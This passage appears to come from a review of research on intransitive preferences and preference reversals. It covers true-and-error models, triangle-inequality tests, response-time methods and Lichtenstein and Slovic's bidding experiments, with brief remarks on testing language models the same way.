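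Now suppose that A dominates B, so that 25% of the answers are mistakes by any normal standard. If everyone truly preferred A, an error rate of 11.3% would explain fewer than half of these mistakes. The rest must come from people who choose B systematically, perhaps because they follow a rule such as always taking the safer option. If instead 64 people had chosen A twice, four had chosen B twice and 32 had switched, 16 in each direction, the model would give e = 0.2 and p = 1, so all the choices of B would be errors. A single round of questions would have shown 25% of people choosing B in the first case and 20% in the second, which would give little indication that the explanations differ.

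The same method works for cycles. Three options allow eight possible patterns of true preference, two of them cyclic, and each pair of options has its own error rate. Asking about all three pairs twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers, which is enough to estimate the share of people with each pattern. Most of the information comes from people who repeat a cycle. If the error rate is 15% on every pair, someone whose true preferences are cyclic will give that cycle both times in 38% of cases (0.85⁶), while someone who truly ranks A above B above C will give the same cycle both times in only about 1.2%.

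Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied the model to lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna had designed to provoke cycles. For one triple of lotteries, 26 of 100 people made the same cycle twice, far too many for error alone to explain. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, welcomed the reanalysis as generally supporting the original evidence of intransitivity.

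The true-and-error model relies heavily on its assumption that switching within a session is error. Most of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants who switched between consecutive screens said they did so on purpose, but the model would count all of those switches as errors. It also usually assumes that people who prefer A and people who prefer B are equally likely to make an error. If Birnbaum drops this assumption in the 100-person example, any value of p from about 0.65 to 0.85 fits the data equally well. He can still reject p = 1, so he can still conclude that some people truly prefer B.

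### When unequal errors look like intransitive preferences

Regret theory, an economic theory in which people compare what they get with what they turned down, predicts cycles in one direction but not the other. In the early 1990s, some economists therefore treated a surplus of cycles in one direction as evidence of intransitive preferences, because they expected random errors to produce cycles equally often in both directions. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, objected that errors could produce the same surplus if people made more errors on some questions than on others.

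Suppose again that everyone ranks A above B above C, with error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃ on the choices A–B, B–C and A–C. The cycle in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A has probability (1−e₁)(1−e₂)e₃, and the opposite cycle has probability e₁e₂(1−e₃). In one of Birnbaum's examples, the error rates are 30%, 40% and 10%, so 4% of people show the first cycle and 11% show the opposite one. If the rates on B–C and A–C are instead 10% and 40%, 25% show the first cycle and 2% the opposite one. The first cycle is now the more common one, and the gap between the two is larger, although nobody's ranking has changed.

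Even when the error rate is the same for every pair, one cycle is more common than its opposite, because it takes one error and the opposite takes two. With e = 0.2, 13% of people make the first cycle and 3% the opposite one. Birnbaum uses this to reinterpret an experiment by Day and Loomes. They found 10 cycles in one direction and 4 in the other, then 3 and 14 when they divided all the chances of winning by four. The reversal is hard to explain with regret theory. But if people have transitive preferences and favor the safer lotteries in the first set and the riskier ones in the second, error rates of 20% would produce 13 and 3, then 3 and 13. Day and Loomes didn't repeat their questions, so nobody can tell whether this happened.

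Sopher and Gigliotti's own model had a similar problem. It had more unknowns than their data could determine, and it assumed transitivity from the start. Explaining the cycles also required large error rates, some above 25%. Birnbaum and Schmidt argued in 2008 that researchers should measure each question's error rate by repeating the question, rather than assume that the rates are equal or choose whatever values make the cycles disappear.

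The table gives the rates for several choosers, none of whom has a cyclic preference at any moment.

| Chooser | Average switching rate | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, 15% error on every pair | 25.5% | 12.75% |
| Bradley–Terry, choosing the favorite 85%, 85% and 97% of the time | 19% | 4.4% |
| One ranking, errors of 30% (A–B), 40% (B–C) and 10% (A–C) | 36% | 15% |
| One ranking, errors of 30% (A–B), 10% (B–C) and 40% (A–C) | 36% | 27% |
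| The adviser, drawing a new ranking for every choice | 44% | 33% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% |

The share of cyclic triples could be 15% or 27% at the same average switching rate of 36%, depending only on which pairs people find difficult. A researcher therefore needs a switching rate for each pair in the triple to estimate excess cycles. Halving the average switching rate gives only a rough estimate of the share of triples that random error would make cyclic.

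### Are repeated answers independent?

Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another and that the probability of each answer doesn't change during the experiment. The researchers try to ensure this by putting unrelated questions between related ones. Birnbaum considers the assumption false, and he and Regenwetter's group have argued about it since 2011.

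Birnbaum's simplest evidence comes from an experiment in which 327 people made each choice twice. On one pair of gambles, about two-thirds of the answers favored the safer one. If everyone's two answers had been independent draws with those probabilities, about 146 people would have switched, but only 71 did. This isn't surprising, since people have different tastes and tend to stick to them. The result counts against modeling everyone's answers as independent draws with the same probabilities, but it doesn't show whether a single person's answers are independent.

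Birnbaum reanalyzed individual participants' answers from Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, in which 18 people answered each question 20 times. For 15 of the 18, answers were less alike the further apart they were given. In Birnbaum's later experiment, 22 students changed their answers 13.5% of the time within a session and 18.1% of the time between sessions. Spicer and colleagues also found that answers agreed less the further apart they were. These results suggest that preferences drift, so a person's answers in one sitting are more alike than independent draws would be.

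Cha, Regenwetter and three co-authors replied in 2013. According to Birnbaum's *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013), they argued that the violations didn't replicate and that his tests had unknown rates of false alarms. They also claimed that the true-and-error model itself assumes independent answers, and that it would become untestable if it let people change their true preferences between blocks of questions. Birnbaum seems to be right about the last two points. The model assumes that errors are independent, which makes answers independent only if there is a single true preference. It is also testable, because it requires equal numbers of people to switch in each direction. It would fail if, out of 100 people, five switched from A to B and 20 from B to A. On false alarms, Birnbaum reports that the two sides' methods barely differ, with a result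 at the 0.05 level by his method coming out at 0.047 by theirs.

A test based only on how often someone chooses each option can miss cycles completely. Suppose someone answers all three questions about A, B and C in each of 100 sessions. In one case, she follows the adviser's three rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) about equally often and never makes a cycle within a session. In another, she makes one cycle in 66 sessions and the opposite cycle in the other 34. In both cases she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A about two-thirds of the time, which satisfies the triangle inequality. Cha and colleagues conceded that their methods misdiagnose hypothetical cases like this. Birnbaum also found a real case, in which a student made the same cycle on all four triples throughout the last eight of 30 sessions, but the student's overall percentages satisfied the triangle inequality on every triple.

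An experimenter can make a language model's answers independent by asking each question in a fresh session with the same prompt and settings, but this removes the information that the true-and-error model needs. If the language model answers "1" 70% of the time, the true-and-error formulas always give a single true preference for "1" and an error rate of 30%. A mixture in which 70% of the rankings favor "1" predicts exactly the same answers, so repeating one question in fresh sessions can't show which description is right. Asking several questions in the same session might, but then earlier answers can influence later ones.

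## How often people's choices form cycles

The best-known evidence that people choose in cycles comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky built five lotteries in which the prize falls a little each time the chance of winning rises a little. Regenwetter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

| Lottery | a | b | c | d | e |
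|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |
| Expected value | $8.17 | $8.87 | $9.45 | $9.92 | $10.27 |

The chances of winning in neighboring lotteries differ by 1/24, or about four percentage points. A person might ignore such a small difference and take the bigger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But the chances of winning in a and e differ by about 17 percentage points. If she finds that difference too large to ignore, she chooses e over a and completes a cycle. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

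The number of cycles depends on how large a difference she ignores. If she ignores differences of up to 3/24, she chooses the bigger prize in every pair except a and e, and three of the ten triples form cycles. If she ignores differences of up to 2/24, five triples form cycles, the most possible with five options. So even someone who follows an intransitive rule perfectly has a cycle rate of at most 50% on these lotteries.

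Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. These eight chose between each pair of lotteries 20 times, with other lotteries mixed in. He treated the lottery a person chose more often in each pair as the one they preferred, and concluded that several people violated weak stochastic transitivity.

Because of the screening, the experiment cannot be used to estimate how common cycles are. Screening was a sensible way to find out whether anyone chooses in cycles, but the other ten volunteers never took the main test. Even if all eight participants had chosen in cycles, the share among the original 18 could have been anything from 44% to 100%.

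In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had also overestimated the strength of his evidence. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and the standard statistical table he used doesn't apply to such hypotheses. With the correct table, only one of his violations was significant. If none of the ten excluded volunteers would have shown a significant violation, the rate among all the volunteers was one in 18, or about 6%.

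A person's majority choices can easily form a cycle by chance. Someone who is indifferent among three lotteries and picks at random from each pair has about a 25% chance of this, ignoring ties. Repeating the questions doesn't lower that chance, because both lotteries in a pair are still equally likely to be chosen more often.

Few researchers noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's article in the preceding 20 years but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. They also counted 110 studies after 1985 that reported Tversky's result as a demonstration of intransitivity or of irrational choice. The correction is disputed, though. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reanalyzed the data with Bayesian methods and supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the models compared in that analysis did not include a mixture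 of transitive rankings.

### A replication without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues rejected weak stochastic transitivity as a test because the adviser with three classrooms violates it even though each of her rankings is transitive. They instead tested the triangle inequality, p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1, where p(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y. Five lotteries give 20 of these inequalities, and choice probabilities that satisfy all 20 can always come from some mixture of rankings. They tested the 20 together because testing them one by one would produce too many false alarms.

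Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one of the inequalities, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. Each student made 818 choices, one of which was drawn at random to count for payment. The experiment used Tversky's lotteries, a second set of money lotteries with equal expected values, which should have made the choices harder, and a third set with goods as prizes.

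The 18 students each chose from three sets of lotteries, which gave 54 tests. In 18 of the tests, the student's choices broke at least one inequality, but only two of these violations were statistically significant, and both came from the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect two or three significant violations in 54 tests even if everyone's choices came from transitive rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues also found no significant violations among five people whom Tsai and Böckenholt had tested many times, and only four in 107 sets of pooled choices from earlier studies.

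Even so, the students' choices formed cycles in 10.9% of triples on Tversky's lotteries and 11.5% on the money lotteries with equal expected values. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's first answers to all ten pairs, then the second answers, and so on, and counted the cycles among the resulting 200 triples per student for each set of lotteries. The rates above come from adding up those counts for all 18 students. Random error could account for all of these cycles, since error alone would produce cycles in 5% to 15.5% of triples for people who switch answers as often as participants in other lottery experiments.

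Individual students' choices formed cycles between 0 and 55 times out of 200 (27.5%). The student with 55 cycles passed the test. Someone who flipped a coin for every choice would also pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a person has transitive preferences. It rules out a strong tendency to cycle in one direction but, as Birnbaum objects, it doesn't rule out cycling in one direction on some days and in the other on the rest.

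Regenwetter and colleagues defend the test's sensitivity with a simulation. They drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce, generated 20 answers per pair from each, and detected the violation 76.6% of the time. They also found significant violations in four of the 12 birds in an experiment by Waite, so the test can detect cycles in real choices. But the dispute with Birnbaum is mainly about choosers whose probabilities satisfy the inequality, and the simulation didn't include any.

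### Comparing options one feature at a time

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalyzed Tversky's data and six replications, including Regenwetter and colleagues' own, and came to the opposite conclusion. They started from Tversky's additive difference model, in which a person compares two lotteries feature by feature, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the advantages on each side. A participant in one of the replications described something like this, saying he chose a lottery because the drop in the chance of winning "does not correspond to the increase in payoff."

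This way of choosing produces cycles when large differences on one feature count disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose that each step up in prize on Tversky's list is worth one point, and that a difference of k steps in the chance of winning is worth 0.3k² points. A person then prefers the bigger prize when two gambles are one step apart (1 point to 0.3), two steps apart (2 to 1.2) or three steps apart (3 to 2.7). Between a and e, which are four steps apart, the person prefers the better chance (4.8 to 4). If the chance of winning were also worth a fixed number of points per step, the same feature would decide the choice at every distance and there would be no cycles.

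Ranyard and colleagues found that a simplified version of this model fitted most participants' choices very well. Many participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicted. Many of those whose choices were transitive seemed to use only one feature, for instance by always taking the bigger prize.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as intransitive. Ranyard and colleagues keep Tversky's criterion, a cycle of majority choices, but Regenwetter and colleagues don't accept such a cycle as evidence of intransitivity. Neither side's analysis rules out the other's explanation. A model that predicts cycles can fit the choices of someone whose rankings vary, and a mixture of rankings can fit the choices of someone who follows an intransitive rule with a lot of noise.

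Newer evidence supports the idea that cycles come from comparing options feature by feature. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which some people violated transitivity even by the kind of statistical test Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. People were much more likely to choose transitively when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole. How often a person's choices form cycles therefore depends partly on how the options are displayed, and the same may be true of language models.

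### Using response times to rule out error

Choice frequencies alone can't settle the dispute, so Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) also used data on how long people took to choose in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, a working paper in circulation since 2022. It is well established that people make more errors and take longer to choose when two options are close in value, so errors should tend to be slow.

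To see why this helps, suppose that a person's valuation of two lotteries fluctuates. On 60% of occasions x seems better than y by one point, and on the other 40% y seems better than x by three points. She chooses x more often, but on average she values y more, because 0.4 × 3 is greater than 0.6 × 1. An observer who knew only her choices would wrongly conclude that she prefers x. But a three-point difference is easy to judge, so she chooses y quickly and x slowly, and an observer who also timed her choices would have reason to doubt that conclusion.

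Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a condition on the whole distribution of response times. They conclude that someone prefers x to y if, for every time limit t,

p(x,y) F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) F(y,x)(t)

where F(x,y)(t) is the share of her choices of x that she made within time t. (The preference is strict if the left side is larger for at least one t.) In other words, choices of x must be at least as common as choices of y among her fastest answers, among her fastest and moderately fast answers, and so on up to all of them. Suppose she chooses x 12 times and y eight times. If she made five of the choices of x and two of the choices of y within the first second, and x stays ahead from then on, she prefers x. If she made three choices of x and four of y within the first second, the method gives no verdict.

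A cycle counts as genuine only if every choice in it passes the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate this with two people who chose among lotteries much like Tversky's, with prizes from $400 to $500. One person's choices formed a cycle with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, and all three passed. The other person's cycle had majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the last choice failed, so noise could have caused it.

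They applied the method to two existing experiments, both with real payments. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people chose between 20 pairs of lotteries, 48 times each. On average, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity on 20.56% of 95 possible cycles. In the second, Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people choose between ten pairs, 20 times each, while in a brain scanner. These participants violated it on 15.42% of 306 possible cycles.

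These percentages aren't comparable with the 11% of triples in Regenwetter and colleagues' replication, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues included cycles through more than three lotteries and used majority choices, which removes most of the random error. Someone who picks the worse lottery 15% of the time will pick it at least 10 times out of 20 for only about one pair in 4,000. Simple slips therefore can't explain violation rates of 15% to 21%, although near-indifference or changing rankings might.

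The response times were conclusive for every choice in only 20.82% of the possible cycles in Davis-Stober's data and 54.25% in Kalenscher's. Of those cycles, 19.24% in Davis-Stober's data and 13.83% in Kalenscher's were genuinely intransitive. That is about 4% of all possible cycles in the first experiment and 6% to 8% in the second. These two shares are lower bounds, since some of the inconclusive cycles may also be genuinely intransitive.

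Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suspect that genuine cycles are about as common among the undecided cases as among the decided ones, though they call their evidence only suggestive. In two comparisons, the share of intransitive cycles among the decided cases did not differ significantly from the share of majority cycles overall. But both differences were close to significant (p = 0.07), and a majority cycle may be due to noise, so the similarity is weak evidence about the undecided cases.

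The rates also varied widely from person to person. Among the cycles that the method could judge, the share that was genuinely intransitive ranged from 2% to 40% in Davis-Stober's data and from 0% to 50% in Kalenscher's. The most common pattern was a chain of small trades that a person wouldn't accept all at once. For example, in the reverse of Tversky's cycle, people repeatedly gave up a little of the prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a lot of that chance to get the original prize back.

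Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive because no model with transitive preferences and noise could produce these choices and response times. That holds only if people always choose faster when their preferences are stronger. The adviser in the earlier example follows a transitive ranking each time, yet picks each place over the next two-thirds of the time. If she chooses faster when one place is much closer than the other, the method can correctly avoid classifying her as intransitive. But if she takes equally long over every choice, the more common choice is ahead at every time limit, and the method wrongly classifies her cycle as genuine. Quick answers given out of habit could cause a similar error. Still, the tendency to take longer over harder choices is one of the more reliable findings in psychology, and the results are good evidence that some cycles in these experiments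 weren't errors.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Birnbaum's true-and-error model estimates error from repeated answers instead of response times, and studies using it have found few genuine cycles for most lotteries. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2008) tested lotteries for which several theories predict cycles, and very few people repeated an intransitive pattern.

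The main exception is the set of 11 triples that Butler and Pogrebna published in 2018. Butler and Pogrebna expected people to choose whichever lottery was more likely to pay the higher amount. In one triple, lottery X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. Anyone who follows this rule will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

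People did choose in cycles, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The first time they saw this triple, 59 of 100 participants chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, and nobody made the predicted cycle. The second time, 39 made the unexpected cycle and 18 made the predicted one. More than half of participants therefore made a cycle each time. If everyone had a transitive ranking and picked the worse lottery less than half the time on each pair, the expected cycle rate would be at most 50%, however the errors were distributed.

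Birnbaum estimated that 51% of people truly had the unexpected cyclic preference on this triple, as did 34% and 38% on two others. These estimates are higher than the shares of people who made the cycle twice (26%, 12% and 17%), because errors can hide cycles as well as create them. Averaged over all 11 triples, the estimate was 18%. Birnbaum calls the violations small but systematic, and says they are more common than in earlier studies.

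He also estimated an average of 11% for the predicted cycle, but this figure is much less reliable. On the triple with X, Y and Z, the estimate was 37% even though nobody made that cycle both times, and the margin of error ran from zero to 52%. The model also fitted this triple poorly. It implies that as many people should switch into a cycle as out of it, but 33 people switched out of the unexpected cycle after the first round and only 13 switched into it, possibly because Butler and Pogrebna asked participants to rank the three lotteries between rounds, which may have made some notice the conflict. The other two triples with high estimates don't have this problem, so the evidence for genuine cycles doesn't depend on the most extreme case.

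An average of 18% could mean that everyone has cyclic preferences some of the time or that a few people have them nearly always. To find out, Birnbaum had 22 people choose between lotteries of the same design, presenting each choice twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of the 22 (32%) showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time, while most of the others made choices consistent with transitivity. The true preferences of 14 people changed during the experiment. Cyclic preferences therefore seem to occur in a minority of people and don't always last.

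None of this shows how often people's choices form cycles in general. Butler and Pogrebna looked for lotteries that would produce cycles, and Tversky looked for people whose choices would form them. Anyone testing a language model on Butler and Pogrebna's triples would need to compare it with people who had answered the same triples.

### Cycles outside money

The third set of lotteries in Regenwetter and colleagues' replication had prizes of roughly equal value, such as 40 movie rentals, 40 coffees, 15 sandwiches or seven paperbacks. Each student's favorites came with the lowest chances of winning. The 18 students cycled on about 11% of triples when the prizes were money, but on only 2.7% when they were goods. They may have reasoned the same way in both cases but found the choices between goods easier, because they had firmer opinions about coffee and sandwiches than about an extra $1.40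 at slightly worse odds.

One study of people's motives found that 8% of triples were intransitive and that 32% of people had at least one intransitive triple. Even for age, height and weight, the rate was 2.6%. These have a true order, so any cycle among them must be a mistake. The 2.6% is therefore a rough estimate of how often carelessness or misjudgment alone produces cycles. Subtracting it from 8% would probably overstate how many cycles come from inconsistent preferences, though, because motives are likely to be harder to compare than heights.

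The table sets the raw rates beside the part that error can't easily explain. The denominators differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Choices | People | Raw rate | What error can't easily explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's lotteries, original experiment | 8, screened | 6 of 8 people broke a triangle inequality | 1 of 8 people |
| Tversky's lotteries, Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | 10.9% of triples | 1 of 18 people |
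| Money lotteries with equal expected values, Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | 11.5% of triples | 1 of 18 people (the same student) |
| Lotteries for goods, Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | 2.7% of triples | Nobody |
| Davis-Stober's lotteries, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | 60 | 20.56% of possible cycles, by majority choice | At least 4% of possible cycles |
| Kalenscher's lotteries, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | 30 | 15.42% of possible cycles, by majority choice | At least 6% to 8% of possible cycles |
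| Butler and Pogrebna's most cyclic triple, Birnbaum | 100 | 59% of people in the first round, 57% in the second | About 51% of people (the model fits poorly) |
| All 11 of Butler and Pogrebna's triples, Birnbaum | 100 | 11% made the same cycle twice, averaged over triples | About 18% of people, averaged over triples |
| Motives | Not stated | 8% of triples | Not estimated |
| Age, height and weight | Not stated | 2.6% of triples | None, since a true order exists |

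## Reversals between choosing an option and pricing it

A cycle takes at least three options, but people can contradict themselves about just two if an experimenter asks about them in different ways. Suppose someone can play one of these bets:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

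The two bets have almost identical expected values, $3.95 and $3.94. She chooses the safer bet. An hour later, the experimenter asks her to imagine that she owns a ticket for each bet and to name the lowest price she would accept for it. She names $3.90 for the safer bet and $6 for the long shot, so she puts the higher price on the bet she turned down.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested 173 male undergraduates on this pair of bets and five others like it. When a student chose the safer bet, he priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, a pattern economists call a standard reversal. Students made the opposite reversal, pricing the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot, only 6% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the students made a standard reversal every time they chose the safer bet.

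The students didn't think of themselves as indifferent. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average was 2.94. Their ratings were just as high for preferences they later reversed as for those they didn't.

In a second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people the most they would pay for each bet. Standard reversals became less common and opposite ones more common. People usually demand more to sell a bet than they would pay for it, especially when the bet is a long shot. Students who were selling priced the long shots at an average of $3.56 above expected value, while those buying priced them 4 cents below it. The second experiment also used different bets, many of them smaller, so the switch from selling prices to buying prices may not fully explain the change in reversals.

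The third experiment used real money. Fourteen men made each choice and named each price three times. Only the last round counted, and they were reminded of their earlier answers before it. After a participant named his selling price for a bet, a roulette wheel determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he played it. An honest price is the best strategy because too high a price can lose him a good sale and too low a price can force him into a bad one.

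| Experiment | People | Price requested | Bets played | Standard reversals (% of choices of the safer bet) | Opposite reversals (% of choices of the long shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | Selling | No | 83% | 6% |
| Second | 66 | Buying | No | 51% | 27% |
| Third | 14 | Selling | Yes | 56% | 11% |

One participant chose a safer bet over a long shot all three times. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, which was the most it could pay, and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550, although its expected value was 385. If he traded according to his final answers, someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, give him the safer bet in exchange for it, buy the safer bet back for 400, and repeat the cycle, gaining 150 points each time.

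Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 men and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing how someone could exploit their reversals. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

### Replications

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the experiment in a Las Vegas casino for *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Patrons also reversed their preferences, whether the bets would make or lose them money on average.

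Economists were slower to accept the result. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." But Collins and James (2015) note that the reversals persisted through all the changes to the method made by Grether and Plott, who reported that real payments made the effect stronger.

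According to Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, standard reversals usually occur 50% to 80% of the time when people choose the safer bet, and opposite reversals occur less than 20% of the time when they choose the long shot. Most experimenters have treated this asymmetry, rather than the total number of reversals, as the evidence that people aren't just making mistakes.

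### How much asymmetry errors can produce

Suppose that each of 100 people truly prefers one of the two bets. They choose the wrong bet 20% of the time and put their prices in the wrong order 10% of the time, and the two errors are independent. Anyone who makes exactly one of these errors will reverse, so the expected number of reversals is 26:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The total is the same whichever bet people prefer, but the direction of the reversals isn't. If half of the people prefer each bet, there will be 13 reversals in each direction, and both conditional rates will be 26%. If only 20 people prefer the safer bet and 80 prefer the long shot, the expected answers are:

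| | Safer bet priced higher | Long shot priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet chosen | 16 | 16 |
| Long shot chosen | 10 | 58 |

Now 50% of those who choose the safer bet make a standard reversal (16 of 32), while 15% of those who choose the long shot make the opposite one (10 of 68). These rates look much like real ones, but each person in the example has a single preference and makes random errors. Most of the standard reversals come from people who prefer the long shot, choose the safer bet by mistake, and then price both bets correctly.

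The asymmetry can be even larger. If all 100 people prefer the long shot, the standard reversal rate is 90% and the opposite rate is 10%. With no pricing errors, the rates would be 100% and 0%. Braga therefore argues that reversal rates conditional on choice aren't a meaningful measure of systematic inconsistency.

He also doubts Grether and Plott's claim about payment, which relied on these rates. Suppose 50 of 100 unpaid people choose the safer bet and 28 of them reverse, a rate of 56%. If payment leads more people to choose the long shot, there might be only 36 of 100 paid people who choose the safer bet, of whom 25 reverse. The rate would then rise to 69% even though fewer people reversed.

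Comparing all the choices with all the prices is a better test of the error explanation. If people make each kind of error less than half the time, the bet that most of them truly prefer should be chosen more often than the other and also priced higher more often. In the example, people choose the long shot 68 times and price it higher 74 times. But in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the students chose the safer bet 51% of the time and priced it higher only 12% of the time.

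The 39-point gap between those two percentages is also the difference between standard and opposite reversals as shares of all answers (42.5% and 3.1%). If people choose the wrong bet 20% of the time, errors can create a gap of at most 20 points in this direction, even if everyone prefers the long shot and prices it perfectly. An error rate of 20% is a high estimate, since it would make people switch on 32% of repeated choices, slightly more than in any of the experiments on repeated lottery choices. The gap in the third experiment was 27 points, also too large for errors at this rate. In the second it was only 14 points, but the students chose the safer bet more than half the time, which they wouldn't have done if most of them had preferred the long shot and rarely chosen wrongly.

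Lichtenstein and Slovic also rejected the error explanation, but their test was weak. Their equations had no real solution for the share of people who preferred the safer bet, so they set it at one-half and showed that the two kinds of reversal weren't equally common. Braga instead looked for the values that best fitted the data. For the first experiment, the best fit had 12% of people preferring the safer bet, errors in 46% of choices, and no pricing errors. This model predicts conditional reversal rates of 86% and 10%, close to the observed 83% and 6%, but a statistical test rejected it in all three experiments. It also implies that people chose almost at random, which is hard to reconcile with how strongly they said they preferred the bets they chose.

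Braga then tried a mixture model, in which people draw a new ranking for the choice and for each price. Suppose someone is equally likely to value the safer bet and the long shot at £3 and £2, £5 and £4, or £1 and £6. She chooses the safer bet two-thirds of the time, but because she draws a new ranking for each price, she prices it higher only one-third of the time. Models like this can match many of the published results exactly, but only by assuming strange preferences, since few people would value a nearly certain prize at £1 one moment and £5 the next.

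### Overpricing or intransitive preferences?

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A safer bet needs only a small adjustment, because the prize is almost certain, but a long shot needs a large one. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature.

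Their second experiment supports this account. Across its 49 pairs, people were more likely to price the long shot higher when its prize was many times larger than the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss and 34% when it had the smaller one, but the size of the losses made no difference to which bet they priced higher.

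Reversals could also come from circular preferences rather than overpricing. If a person prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safer bet, she can price both bets accurately and still choose the safer bet while pricing the long shot higher. Tversky and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding choices between each bet and a sum of money between the two prices.

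The seller chose the safer bet over the long shot but asked $3.90 for the safer bet and $6 for the long shot. The experimenter now asks her to choose between $5 and each bet in turn. If she prefers $5 to the long shot, her price of $6 was too high. If she prefers the safer bet to $5, her price of $3.90 was too low. If she prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safer bet, both prices agree with these choices, but her choices form a cycle because she first chose the safer bet over the long shot.

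Tversky and colleagues found that the main cause of these reversals was that people overpriced long shots. They attribute this to scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to a feature when it is measured in the same units as their answer. A price is in dollars, so the dollar prize counts for more in pricing than in choosing. Scale compatibility also explains a reversal they found with delayed payments, where people chose one payment but put a higher immediate cash value on another.

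Loomes, Starmer and Sugden defended the intransitive explanation around 1990. Regret theory predicts a cycle in which people choose the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over a sum of money, and the money over the safer bet. When Loomes and his colleagues replaced the pricing questions with direct choices between these options, they found more cycles in this direction than in the opposite one. Overpricing can't have caused those cycles, because nobody named a price. Sopher and Gigliotti objected to evidence of this kind because unequal error rates could have caused the imbalance.

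More recent evidence points to a larger role for intransitivity, at least for delayed payments. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) found reversals about as often as Tversky and colleagues had, even after adjusting for the variability and imprecision of people's answers. It found both substantial intransitivity in people's choices and overpricing: people overvalued both payments, by different amounts, compared with what their choices implied. It is less clear whether intransitivity is equally important for lotteries, because people may find delays harder or easier to weigh than risks.

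### Imprecise preferences

People may also reverse because they have only a rough idea of what a bet is worth. Someone might be sure that the long shot is worth between $2 and $9 but have no firm view of where in that range. The safer bet leaves less room for doubt, since it can't be worth more than its $4 prize. People can therefore price the long shot much too high, but not the safer bet.

Braga calculates how strong this effect could be for two bets, a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32. If people priced each bet by picking a random amount between zero and its prize, they would price the long shot higher 87.5% of the time. Braga says that real prices aren't that random, but smaller errors could favor the long shot too. This is a problem for the simple error model, which assumes that people are equally likely to put the prices in the wrong order whichever bet they prefer.

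In 2007, Butler and Loomes tested the role of imprecision by asking people what sum of money was as good as a bet and what chance of winning a fixed larger prize was as good. Most reversals went in the standard direction when people answered in money and in the opposite direction when they answered in chances. This suggests that the usual asymmetry depends on the scale people use to answer, and isn't just a liking for long shots that appears whenever people value bets one at a time. The result doesn't clearly favor imprecision over scale compatibility, though, because scale compatibility also predicts that people will give more weight to prizes when answering in money and more weight to chances when answering in chances.

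### Experience and markets

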